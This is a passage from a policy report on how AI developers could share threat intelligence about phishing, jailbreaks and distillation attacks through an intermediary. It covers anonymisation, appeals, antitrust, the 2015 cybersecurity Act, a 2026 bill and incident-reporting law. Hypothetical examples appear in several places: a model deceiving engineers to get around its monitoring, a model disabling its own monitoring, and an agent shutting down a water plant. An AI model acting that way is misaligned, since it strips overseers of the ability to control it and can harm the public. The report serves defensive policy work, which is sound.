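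These rules partly follow advice from BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effect on human rights. BSR said companies should act on a signal only after sufficient checks. It also warned that too much publicity might encourage governments to demand user information from Lantern or its members.

AI developers could copy the rules for reviewing signals, but their evidence will often be less clear. An image of child abuse is illegal whatever the user's intention, whereas a request for a polite email about payroll could come from a phisher or an actual payroll office. Developers would probably need more context with each signal, which means sharing more about the user.

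Lantern is a less helpful model for hiding contributors because the Tech Coalition's case studies name the companies that shared the signals, including Meta and Twitch. Companies may be happy to be named because helping to catch a child abuser is good publicity. An AI developer would have less to gain from a case study about how criminals got past its safeguards.

### Unnamed sources and duplicate reports

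Recipients have trouble judging a report when they don't know who sent it. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports it publishes. The lack of verification causes few problems when a pilot reports a confusing sign, because the airport can check the sign. It would cause more if Company A named the criminal group behind the phishing accounts, because Company B couldn't ask how A knew.

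The intermediary can help by grading reports. Intelligence services have long used a two-part grade, with a letter for the source's past reliability and a number for how credible the information is. In a group of six, these grades have to be broad, because if only one member has the top reliability grade, that grade reveals who sent the report.

Hidden sources also make it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose Company B thinks a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that an independent report is three times as likely to appear if the warning is right. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Three independent reports raise them to

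3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%.

But if Company A sent one report to three intermediaries and each passed it on without a name, Company B should still be only 75% sure. It might ban the accounts if it were 96% sure, but investigate further if it were 75% sure.

NASA avoids this within its own system by merging reports before it removes identifying details. Several intermediaries could get a similar result if the contributor attached the same random code to every copy of a report. But a recipient could also use the code to combine different versions of the report. If one intermediary removed the product feature and another removed the date, the two copies together would reveal both.

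### Errors that follow a user from one service to another

Imagine a freelance translator who connects to the internet through the same rented server as the phishing group. Company A bans her along with the thirty accounts and reports her hashed email address. Company B finds a match and closes her account too. She appeals, but Company B can see only the match, not the evidence behind it, and doesn't know which company to ask. She may not know she was reported. If she later persuades Company A that it made a mistake, Company B's ban will remain unless somebody passes on the correction.

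Even a low error rate can affect many people. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, about 69 of the 6,941 pieces of account information on Lantern would be wrong, and each could reach up to 30 other companies. Lantern's second review should catch some errors before anybody loses an account. The Tech Coalition's report omits the number of accounts that members restored after an appeal, so outsiders can't estimate the real rate.

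Members removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. Some removals may have been corrections, but other signals had probably reached the end of their retention period. Only the member that uploaded a signal can remove it, and the Tech Coalition then keeps only the signal's type and removal date. This protects privacy but makes it harder to find out later whether a false signal led to bans elsewhere.

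An intermediary could handle an appeal against a report without revealing who made the report. Company B would send the intermediary the report's code, and the intermediary would ask Company A, which made the report, to check the evidence again. If Company A withdrew the accusation, the intermediary would tell every recipient. The intermediary would need to keep a record of who sent and received each report.

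NASA can destroy the link between a report and the pilot because it doesn't share reports to help other companies ban people. An intermediary for AI developers should probably keep the link until the report expires and then delete it. ENISA's *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* advises storing this kind of secret separately from the data, encrypting it and logging every request to see it.

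### Which remedies are already in use

Human review and careful editing have long been used in other fields. The mathematical methods also work outside research labs, but no AI threat-sharing body appears to have announced that it uses them.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and blurring details | Recipients identify the contributor | In use at NASA and in patient safety |
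| Merging reports before removing names | Duplicates look like independent evidence | In use at NASA |
| Separate human review by each recipient | One company's mistake leads to bans elsewhere | In use in Lantern |
| Keyed hashing | Outsiders guess a user's details | Widely used in internet security |
| Private set intersection | Companies see each other's full lists | Google uses a related method to check for leaked passwords; still a proposal for AI threat sharing |
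| Differential privacy | Published counts expose a contributor | The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census; too noisy for six members |
| Appeals through the intermediary | A wrongly flagged user can't reach the source | A proposal |

Private set intersection is probably the best method for developers to trial. An ordinary server could compare thirty flagged addresses with those of 10 million customers in minutes. Developers would still have to agree on how much evidence they need before adding someone to a list, because the method would match a person flagged by mistake as reliably as a phisher.

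## Competition, liability and reporting law

Private set intersection would let Companies A and B find the flagged accounts they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists, but a banned customer could still sue both companies for agreeing to refuse his business. Rivals who share threat intelligence need some protection from such claims. In the US, the most useful protection comes from the 2015 Act, which Congress wrote for attacks on computer networks and has repeatedly allowed to lapse.

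### Why sharing between rivals can break antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal "per se", which means companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

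Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. An exchange can still be illegal if it helps rivals coordinate without an open agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other their latest prices on request. They had not agreed on what to charge, but the Supreme Court found that the exchange itself had kept prices stable and broken the law.

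The risk for AI developers depends on what they exchange and what they do next.

| What the developers do | Example | Antitrust concern |
|---|---|---|
| Describe an attack | Company A explains how a jailbreak works | Small, unless the report also reveals prices or launch plans |
| Share account data | Company A sends details of suspicious business accounts | The data may amount to a customer list |
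| Agree on a response | All six members refuse the same customers | A group boycott |
| Agree to delay a product | All six hold back their next models for two months | A restriction of output, possibly illegal per se |

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that public-safety justifications still tend to do badly in court, even under the rule of reason. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so company lawyers have good reason to worry even about a claim that would probably fail.

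A neutral intermediary can reduce the risk by deleting prices, sales volumes and customer names before anybody at a rival company sees a report. It can also send reports only to security staff and keep a record of what it sent. Most importantly, it can let each recipient decide for itself whether to ban an account, as Lantern does.

But companies can also collude through an intermediary. If the intermediary recommended banning a customer, and each member complied because it knew the others would, a court could treat this as a single agreement among all six. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

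In their policy statements on health care, the US antitrust agencies once offered a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure. The agencies have since withdrawn those statements, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. The three-month condition would have suited AI threat intelligence badly anyway, because a warning about a phishing campaign is nearly useless after that long.

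### Distillation attacks as a test case

Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation attacks, by contrast, are covert and break the provider's terms.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described such attacks by Chinese companies in early 2026. Anthropic's account was the most detailed. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about

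16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account.

A busy software company could easily send that many, so a developer has to find what connects the accounts. Attackers can make this harder by splitting their prompts among several developers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each developer investigates any group of accounts that sends over a million similar prompts in a month. An attacker who sends 900,000 to each of three developers collects 2.7 million answers without triggering an investigation. A developer might therefore want to see its rivals' data.

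According to Just Security, CNAS has listed account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts as useful information to share. Some of this is commercially sensitive. A record of how thousands of accounts use a model could show a competitor which features sell, and some of the accounts will belong to genuine customers.

In April 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect distillation. Two months later Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security.

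This caution makes some sense. Members can identify distillation by exchanging technical facts, but countering it could mean jointly refusing customers, agreeing on stricter usage limits or coordinating the release of new models. Still, antitrust law doesn't clearly prohibit every such conversation. Competition between the companies may also have discouraged these conversations, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

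The value of stopping distillation is also uncertain. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) argues that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. Just Security reports Meserole's estimate that foreign models used to be 12 to 18 months behind American ones and are now 4 to 6 months behind, partly because of distillation. Toner thinks distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She recommends measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence. This is a good argument for an intermediary that handles many kinds of misuse, since its value wouldn't depend on how much distillation matters.

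### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. A defensive measure, such as an email filter rule, detects or stops an attack. The protections apply only if the company shares for a cybersecurity purpose and follows the Act's other rules, including the duty to remove unrelated personal information.

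| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Private companies can exchange indicators, defensive measures and related help without violating antitrust law | Price-fixing, boycotts, dividing markets, and exchanging prices, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Liability | Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators | Lawsuits over sharing that doesn't follow the Act |
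| Disclosure | Journalists and others can't use freedom-of-information laws to obtain what a company shares with government | Facts that the government obtains some other way |
| Regulatory use | Governments can't use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them | Using the indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules |

Under the U.S. Code, giving an indicator to the federal government also doesn't waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. Companies that submit indicators electronically must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's process to get the liability protection, with some exceptions, such as a bank telling its regulator about a threat.

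Recipients also get some reassurance, because the U.S. Code states that the Act creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on an indicator. If Company B ignored a warning about the phishing accounts and the hospital later sued it for negligence, the hospital could still argue that ordinary law imposes such a duty, but it couldn't base that duty on the Act.

The exclusion of customer lists is awkward for AI developers because a list of 24,000 accounts engaged in distillation is both evidence of an attack and a list of customers. The safest approach is probably to share only accounts that a developer has already investigated, and to leave out what those customers paid. Sharing a whole customer database so that rivals can look for suspicious patterns would be much harder to defend.

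### A law that keeps expiring

The Act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) describes an extension on 12 November that lasted until 30 January 2026. The Act then lapsed again for a few days. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February that ran until 30 September. A stopgap funding bill that September moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

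On 8 December, three days before the deadline, the House introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Senate was still negotiating a larger year-end package.

Few people in Congress or industry seem to want the Act to expire. The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal, and major business groups want ten more years (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). According to The Record, he wants to bar CISA, the agency,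 from any work against online disinformation, although the agency and the Act are not directly linked. Democrats take control of the Senate next year and Paul will give up the chair, which may make a longer renewal easier.

CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) says that sharing slowed but did not collapse during the Act's first lapse. Health-ISAC's security chief reported that companies were less willing to share with the federal government and that less information seemed to be coming back. A software industry representative said that companies involved lawyers more often before sharing anything.

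These are a few people's impressions, and CNAS gives no count of reports before and during the lapse. The Congressional Research Service had warned that private sharing and the market for some cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the Act. Neither collapsed during the six-week lapse, but many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law. They might behave differently if they thought it had ended permanently.

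Retroactive renewal helps companies that kept sharing during a lapse, but they had no guarantee of it at the time. An intermediary could prepare by writing one set of rules for when the Act is in force and another for a lapse. During a lapse, members might continue to share malicious domains, which carry little legal risk, but have a lawyer review anything that identifies a customer before sharing it.

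### Why jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities fit badly

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data.

The Act easily covers the use of a stolen AI access key, because someone is using a system without permission. Its coverage of distillation is more doubtful, because the attacker asks questions and receives answers as any customer would, and Toner describes the resulting breach as contractual. A developer could argue that the attackers got access by fraud, or that the Act's exclusion for breaches of consumer terms doesn't apply to a business contract. Both arguments are plausible, but a company lawyer may not want to be the first to test them in court.

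Jailbreaks are likely to qualify for the Act's protection only if they threaten a computer system, and information about dangerous capabilities is the least likely to qualify. If Company A finds in testing that its new model can help somebody grow a virus, there may be no attacker, breach or action that could count as a threat. The FMF's agreement covers this kind of finding, so its members may be sharing some of their most important information without that protection.

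Congress could add AI to the definitions when it renews the Act, but a lasting renewal is already difficult, and this change would give senators another point to disagree on.

### The 2026 bill on AI security risks

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a separate bipartisan bill on 23 July 2026. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House) has not become law. It would create an antitrust exemption for cooperation on six kinds of risk.

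| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| A "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A state-run laboratory copies a model's hacking abilities |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak produces instructions for growing a virus |
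| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety | An agent shuts down a water plant |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or stop it | A model disables its own monitoring |
| AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | An automated research system produces models that nobody has tested |
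| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits a covered nation | Hackers can reach a model's weights |

The thirty phishing accounts probably wouldn't qualify, because a payroll scam bears little resemblance to an offensive cyber weapon. The treatment of Chinese AI companies is less clear. A private company such as Moonshot AI isn't obviously "owned, controlled, or directed" by China, and a developer often won't know who is behind a group of accounts when it first reports them. But the bill defines a risk as the "potential" for harm, so a developer might be covered without having to prove who the attacker is.

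#### Sharing information

Under the bill, companies could exchange information or help with a covered risk if they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it, though an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve other purposes. The bill would protect a recipient only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it might keep reports about distillation in a system that its sales staff can't open.

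A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that its conduct qualified. This protection is weaker than that of the 2015 Act, which requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing. A company whose conduct did qualify could still spend years producing internal emails to show its purpose.

The bill also covers less than the 2015 Act because it deals only with antitrust. A user could still sue over a privacy violation, and a regulator could still use a report it obtained. However, the bill has no expiry date. Its list of prohibited conduct omits customer lists and future competitive planning, which the 2015 Act mentions. Omitting them could make it easier to share data on suspicious accounts, but it removes an explicit warning against misusing the exemption.

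#### Coordinating delays

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before doing so, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill doesn't require them to wait for an answer before acting.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption wouldn't protect the companies if they failed to prove their case, or if the government showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, if six developers held back a model that finds software flaws, the government might argue that the delay left hospitals unable to find and fix flaws that attackers already knew about.

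The bill bans boycotts under the exemption for information sharing but doesn't repeat the ban for coordinated limits. Members that shared a list of suspected distillers and agreed to refuse service to all of them couldn't rely on the first exemption. They might be able to rely on the second, after notifying the Justice Department, by describing the same agreement as a limit on the "use" of AI. A court would have to decide whether that works, unless Congress clarified the text first.

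### Whether an exemption would protect large firms

Supporters mostly argue that uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. Just Security says that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere, and that getting the agencies' opinion on a specific plan often takes months. It also argues that limiting a new model to trusted partners does little against distillation if a competitor offers a comparable model. The article's writers helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, so they are not neutral. Senator Adam Schiff's office lists Google and Health-ISAC among the supporters of *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

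Critics suspect the largest developers want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

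This could hurt smaller competitors. For example, six leading developers might agree that any model above a certain level of ability needs six months of testing before release. Each could rely on income from its existing products in the meantime, but a start-up with one product might run out of money. The start-up might not find out about the agreement, because the bill would exempt the notice to the Justice Department from public disclosure.

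This objection is much stronger for coordinated delays than for threat intelligence. Telling a rival how a jailbreak works doesn't reduce the number of products on sale, and if anything it lets a small developer benefit from a large one's security team. Officials were also criticizing a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In April, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

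Congress could therefore pass the information-sharing half of the bill first and consider coordinated delays separately. This would do less for people who want to slow down AI development, but it would deal with most of the legal problems an intermediary faces. If Congress kept both halves, requiring a public summary of each notice would make abuse easier to spot.

Some lawyers doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give developers more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. It probably can for simple warnings about attacks, but that doesn't help much if company lawyers still advise against sharing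 them.

### Agency guidance and the European position

Agencies can act faster than Congress. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Cyber threat information is usually technical, and sharing it is very different from sharing prices. A similar statement could cover jailbreaks, distillation and the results of capability tests, ideally with examples of what companies may and may not exchange.

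Like other promises from an administration, such a statement wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, states or later officials. Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months after the 2014 statement, partly because companies wanted more certainty.

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, which had included "safety zones" for arrangements they were unlikely to challenge, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The general zone covered companies with no more than 20% of the market between them, so it would probably have excluded the FMF's six members anyway.

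The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 and sought advice on several subjects, including information sharing (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. The American Action Forum warned in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* that overly detailed rules could discourage useful cooperation. In September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Companies could help by submitting a real sharing plan with the commercially sensitive parts removed.

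The EU has no general antitrust exemption like the one in the 2015 Act. Its competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits meet certain conditions, and companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. Even a single exchange of sensitive commercial information can break this law. The EU encourages banks to share cyber threat information through trusted groups, but the groups' rules must respect competition policy.

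The EU also exempts some joint research from competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes a 2023 regulation recognising that companies with complementary skills can make faster progress together. The exemption might help two developers build a jailbreak detector together, but it wasn't designed for daily warnings about suspicious accounts. An American exemption wouldn't protect the FMF's members from European enforcement, so the intermediary should follow the stricter rules whenever a report could affect customers in both places.

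### When voluntary sharing meets mandatory reporting

Developers increasingly have to tell governments about serious incidents. Three laws matter most for the companies in the FMF.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reporting duty since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
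| What companies must report | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone | Similar incidents | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, which is creating an oversight office in its financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
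| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm |

Most threat intelligence falls well below these thresholds. Company A's phishing accounts wouldn't trigger any of the three laws unless the campaign had much worse consequences, such as shutting down the hospital. The overlap is greatest for the severe risks the FMF focuses on.

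Suppose Company A's engineers suspect on Monday that a model has deceived them to get around its monitoring. They warn the other five members that afternoon, and by Thursday they are sure. If Company A determined on Thursday that an incident had occurred, the RAISE Act would require a report by Sunday. But a regulator might use the warning as evidence that the company already knew on Monday, which would make the report due on Thursday. A cautious lawyer might therefore hold the warning back until Thursday, and the other developers would lose three days they could have spent checking their own models.

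Recipients could have a similar problem. If Company B tests its model after reading the warning and finds the same behaviour, it may have to report an incident of its own. The report would help regulators, but the prospect of having to file one gives Company B a reason not to test thoroughly. A preliminary warning can also contain mistakes, and a plaintiff might later argue that these contradict the official report.

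The 2015 Act restricts how governments use indicators that companies share with them, but it may not stop a regulator from demanding records of what companies told each other through a private intermediary. It also does not change other duties to report to the federal government.

A safe harbour for AI could keep sharing and reporting separate. It might have four rules:

1. A warning to an approved intermediary is not an admission that a reportable incident occurred, and does not start a deadline by itself.
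2. Regulators cannot use the warning as evidence against the company that sent it or received it.
3. Regulators can still obtain the underlying facts, such as system logs, directly from the company.
4. A company loses the protection if it knowingly misses a reporting deadline or uses the intermediary to hide an incident.

The third rule works much like the privilege for patient safety reports, which protects a hospital's analysis but not the medical record. It would stop a company from shielding evidence by sending it to an intermediary. The fourth rule would stop developers from using a consortium to avoid telling the government.

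The rules would need to specify when a deadline does start. It could start when the company's own investigation gives it good reason to believe an incident occurred, whether or not it has warned anyone. Company A would then gain nothing by keeping quiet on Monday. California and New York could each adopt such a rule, or Congress could set one nationally. The EU would have to adopt its own, since an American safe harbour couldn't stop the AI Office from asking Company A when it first knew.

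## Who controls the body and who pays for it

A safe harbour would remove one of Company A's reasons for holding back a warning, but the company would still want to know who runs the intermediary. Legal protection is less reassuring if rivals' executives can read Company A's reports, decide which companies join and cut the budget for checking how members use the data.

### Who sits on the board

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) appoints one director, according to the tax filing for the year to June 2024 reproduced in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, each from a different company. Most work in policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs. C2 ISAC's board, by contrast, consists of security chiefs. Policy executives can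 judge how a regulator might react to a report, but they are less likely to know whether engineers need it urgently, so they should probably leave daily decisions to staff.

Nobody on the board represents hospitals, researchers or the public. The tax filing lists four of the five directors at the time as independent, but on that form "independent" mostly means that the organisation doesn't pay them. When the FMF launched in 2023, it planned to set up an advisory board within months, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. A later version of its governance page still said the FMF would set one up. The current version, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, mentions only the executive director and a board of members' representatives. The FMF consults outside experts on biological risks, but this gives them no formal say in how members share threat intelligence.

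The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, reserves seats on its executive committee for different kinds of member. Under the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Charter*, states and territories have seven of the 16 seats, local governments and schools have five, and tribal governments have two. The committee itself fills the other two. Each kind of member votes only for its own seats (counties for the county seats, for example), so thousands of school districts can't outvote the states.

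The committee can amend the charter but only advises on strategy. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs the MS-ISAC and appoints its secretariat, which can remove inactive committee members in coordination with the chair.

An AI intermediary with six large members and thirty small ones would need voting rules that stop either group from controlling it. With one vote each, the small members would have 30 of the 36 votes and could demand reports that the large ones consider too dangerous to share. If votes were proportional to dues, the large members would probably control every decision. A nine-seat board could give three seats each to large members, small members and independent directors. No group would have a majority, and the independent directors could settle disputes such as whether to publish how many reports members sent each year.

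### GIFCT's reforms

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube formed the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017, according to GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*. GIFCT members share a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, which lets each company find copies on its own service.

Civil-liberties groups and academics objected that a few companies were deciding in private what much of the internet should treat as terrorism. Outsiders couldn't inspect the database. If somebody added a journalist's footage of an attack by mistake, several websites might remove it without the journalist learning why. The translator whom Company A wrongly reported would have much the same problem.

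GIFCT has since become a separate non-profit with its own staff. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on its board as founders, and the members elect up to two more companies each year. Twitter, now X, no longer appears among the founders. Discord and Twitch won the elected seats for 2026 (GIFCT (2025)).

An advisory committee reports on GIFCT's performance every year. Most of its members come from civil society and a minority from governments and international bodies, and a government representative can't chair it. GIFCT publishes these reports and has published a response from its board. GIFCT also releases a yearly transparency report. Seven companies, including Anthropic, joined in 2025 (GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026)).

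These changes haven't given anyone outside the industry a vote. The founders still have at least three of the five seats, and the elected directors also come from technology companies. The advisory committee can criticise the board but can't overrule it, and the board periodically reviews and changes who sits on the committee. A transparency report can give the number of hashes in the database, but a journalist can't learn from that number whether her footage is included.

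Still, GIFCT has gone further than the FMF. The FMF could copy the advisory committee and its published exchange with the board almost immediately, since neither requires outsiders to see a jailbreak. Outside checks on the reports would need more care, because leaked jailbreaks are much more useful to an attacker than leaked hashes.

### Who gets in, and who is left out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three requirements for new members. A company must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, including reviews that can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the FMF's work and support it financially for at least three years.

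The capability test for membership defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be several months behind the leaders and still qualify.

The financial commitment is probably a bigger obstacle for a small developer. The FMF doesn't publish its dues, but its accounts suggest a figure. It collected $2 million in the year to June 2024, when its four founding companies had directors, and $3 million in the following financial year, when it had six members. Both work out at

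2,000,000 / 4 = 3,000,000 / 6 = $500,000 per member.

The first year's accounts also show exactly $500,000 still owed to the FMF, which could be a single unpaid bill. If the estimate is right, joining means committing about $1.5 million over three years. That is a very small sum for Google, but it could pay several engineers at a start-up.

Existing members also have the exclusive right to appoint new ones, according to the tax filing. The six member companies can therefore keep a competitor out of a scheme that might make its product safer. They may have good security reasons for refusing, but an applicant has no obvious way to check those reasons.

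| Who is left out | Security reason | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Each new recipient is another place where a jailbreak could leak | Banned attackers move to companies that haven't had the warning |
| Some open-weight developers | They can't ban people who run downloaded copies, or repair those copies | They may release a dangerous capability that others have already found, and can't take it back |
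| Chinese laboratories | Their government may obtain the reports, and some stand accused of distillation attacks | Attackers can use their models, and their engineers may repeat mistakes that others have fixed |
| Outside researchers | They may want to publish, and are harder to vet than a company's security staff | Members hear late about flaws that researchers find |

The FMF's published criteria do not exclude companies that release open weights, and Meta has done so while a member. The case for including such developers is strongest before a release. If another company has found that a certain kind of training makes models much better at designing viruses, an open-weight developer needs to know before thousands of people download its next model. A warning about thirty phishing accounts would help it much less, unless it also runs its own chatbot.

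The criteria don't mention nationality either. If Meserole is right that foreign models are only four to six months behind American ones, the best Chinese developers would pass the capability test. But it would be strange to send DeepSeek a report on detecting distillation when Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distillation. Excluding Chinese companies from everything is harder to justify. Company A could tell them which kinds of biological question their models should refuse without revealing the jailbreak that exposed the problem. A government AI institute might be a better messenger, since it could also decide whether the warning would reveal too much about American models.

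A second membership tier for small developers and vetted researchers would solve part of the problem. They could receive descriptions of attack techniques, but not working prompts, and pay a small fee or none. An independent panel could hear appeals from companies that the members reject. These changes would increase the risk of leaks, so the panel would need the power to uphold refusals on security grounds as well as overturn them.

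### Who sees what, and what governments receive

The MS-ISAC charter sets four levels of access for members' employees. At the lowest, an employee sees only public information. Higher levels add the centre's reports to members, then alerts about the employee's own organisation, and finally access to a federal information network. Each member's main representatives decide which level their colleagues get. This is sensible because the MS-ISAC can't know which of a county's employees should read an alert about the county's servers.

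An AI intermediary would also have to divide information by how dangerous it is.

| Information | Who might receive it |
|---|---|
| A working jailbreak | Named security staff at developers that can test and repair it |
| A description of the technique | All developers and vetted researchers |
| Phishing domains and stolen passwords | The affected hospital and the ISACs that handle them |
| A summary without sensitive details | Anyone |

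Access to threat intelligence shouldn't depend on how much a member pays. Health-ISAC charges large companies more but gives every paying tier the same benefits. If a body charged more for early warnings, attackers would have the most time to attack the hospitals least able to defend themselves.

Members also need to know who decides what reaches government. Under the Center for Internet Security's *Terms and Conditions for Multi-State Information Sharing & Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) Membership*, last revised in December 2023, data without a Traffic Light Protocol label counts as TLP:RED. But the MS-ISAC may still share a member's data with federal partners unless the member objects in writing. It must remove the member's name before sharing the data with other members, but the terms don't clearly require this for federal partners.

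That default would suit an AI developer badly, because the recipient could be its regulator, though it may suit a county that wants federal help. An AI intermediary should need the contributor's permission to pass on an individual report, except when there is immediate danger to life. It should put that exception in writing and name the person who can use it. Gold Eagle shows why contributors would want a name, since it is unclear which agency there has the final say.

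Other parts of the MS-ISAC's terms would transfer well. If a court or journalist demands a member's data, whoever receives the demand must tell that member, who can then try to block the release. A member can also retract its data, and the MS-ISAC must then delete it and tell others that have copies. Company A would need this rule to correct its false report about the translator.

### Audits and penalties

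The FMF's accounts for the year to June 2024 were unaudited, and it reported no whistleblower policy in its tax filing. It did have a conflict-of-interest policy, which directors had to sign every year. The gaps are understandable because this was the FMF's first year and it had no employee besides its director until March 2024. It may have filled them since.

An ordinary financial audit wouldn't reveal whether Company B had used a safety report to improve its coding assistant. An auditor would have to check who opened the report and what they did with it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among security priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked for bias, but the example shows why the intermediary, not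 the company being audited, should choose and pay the auditor.

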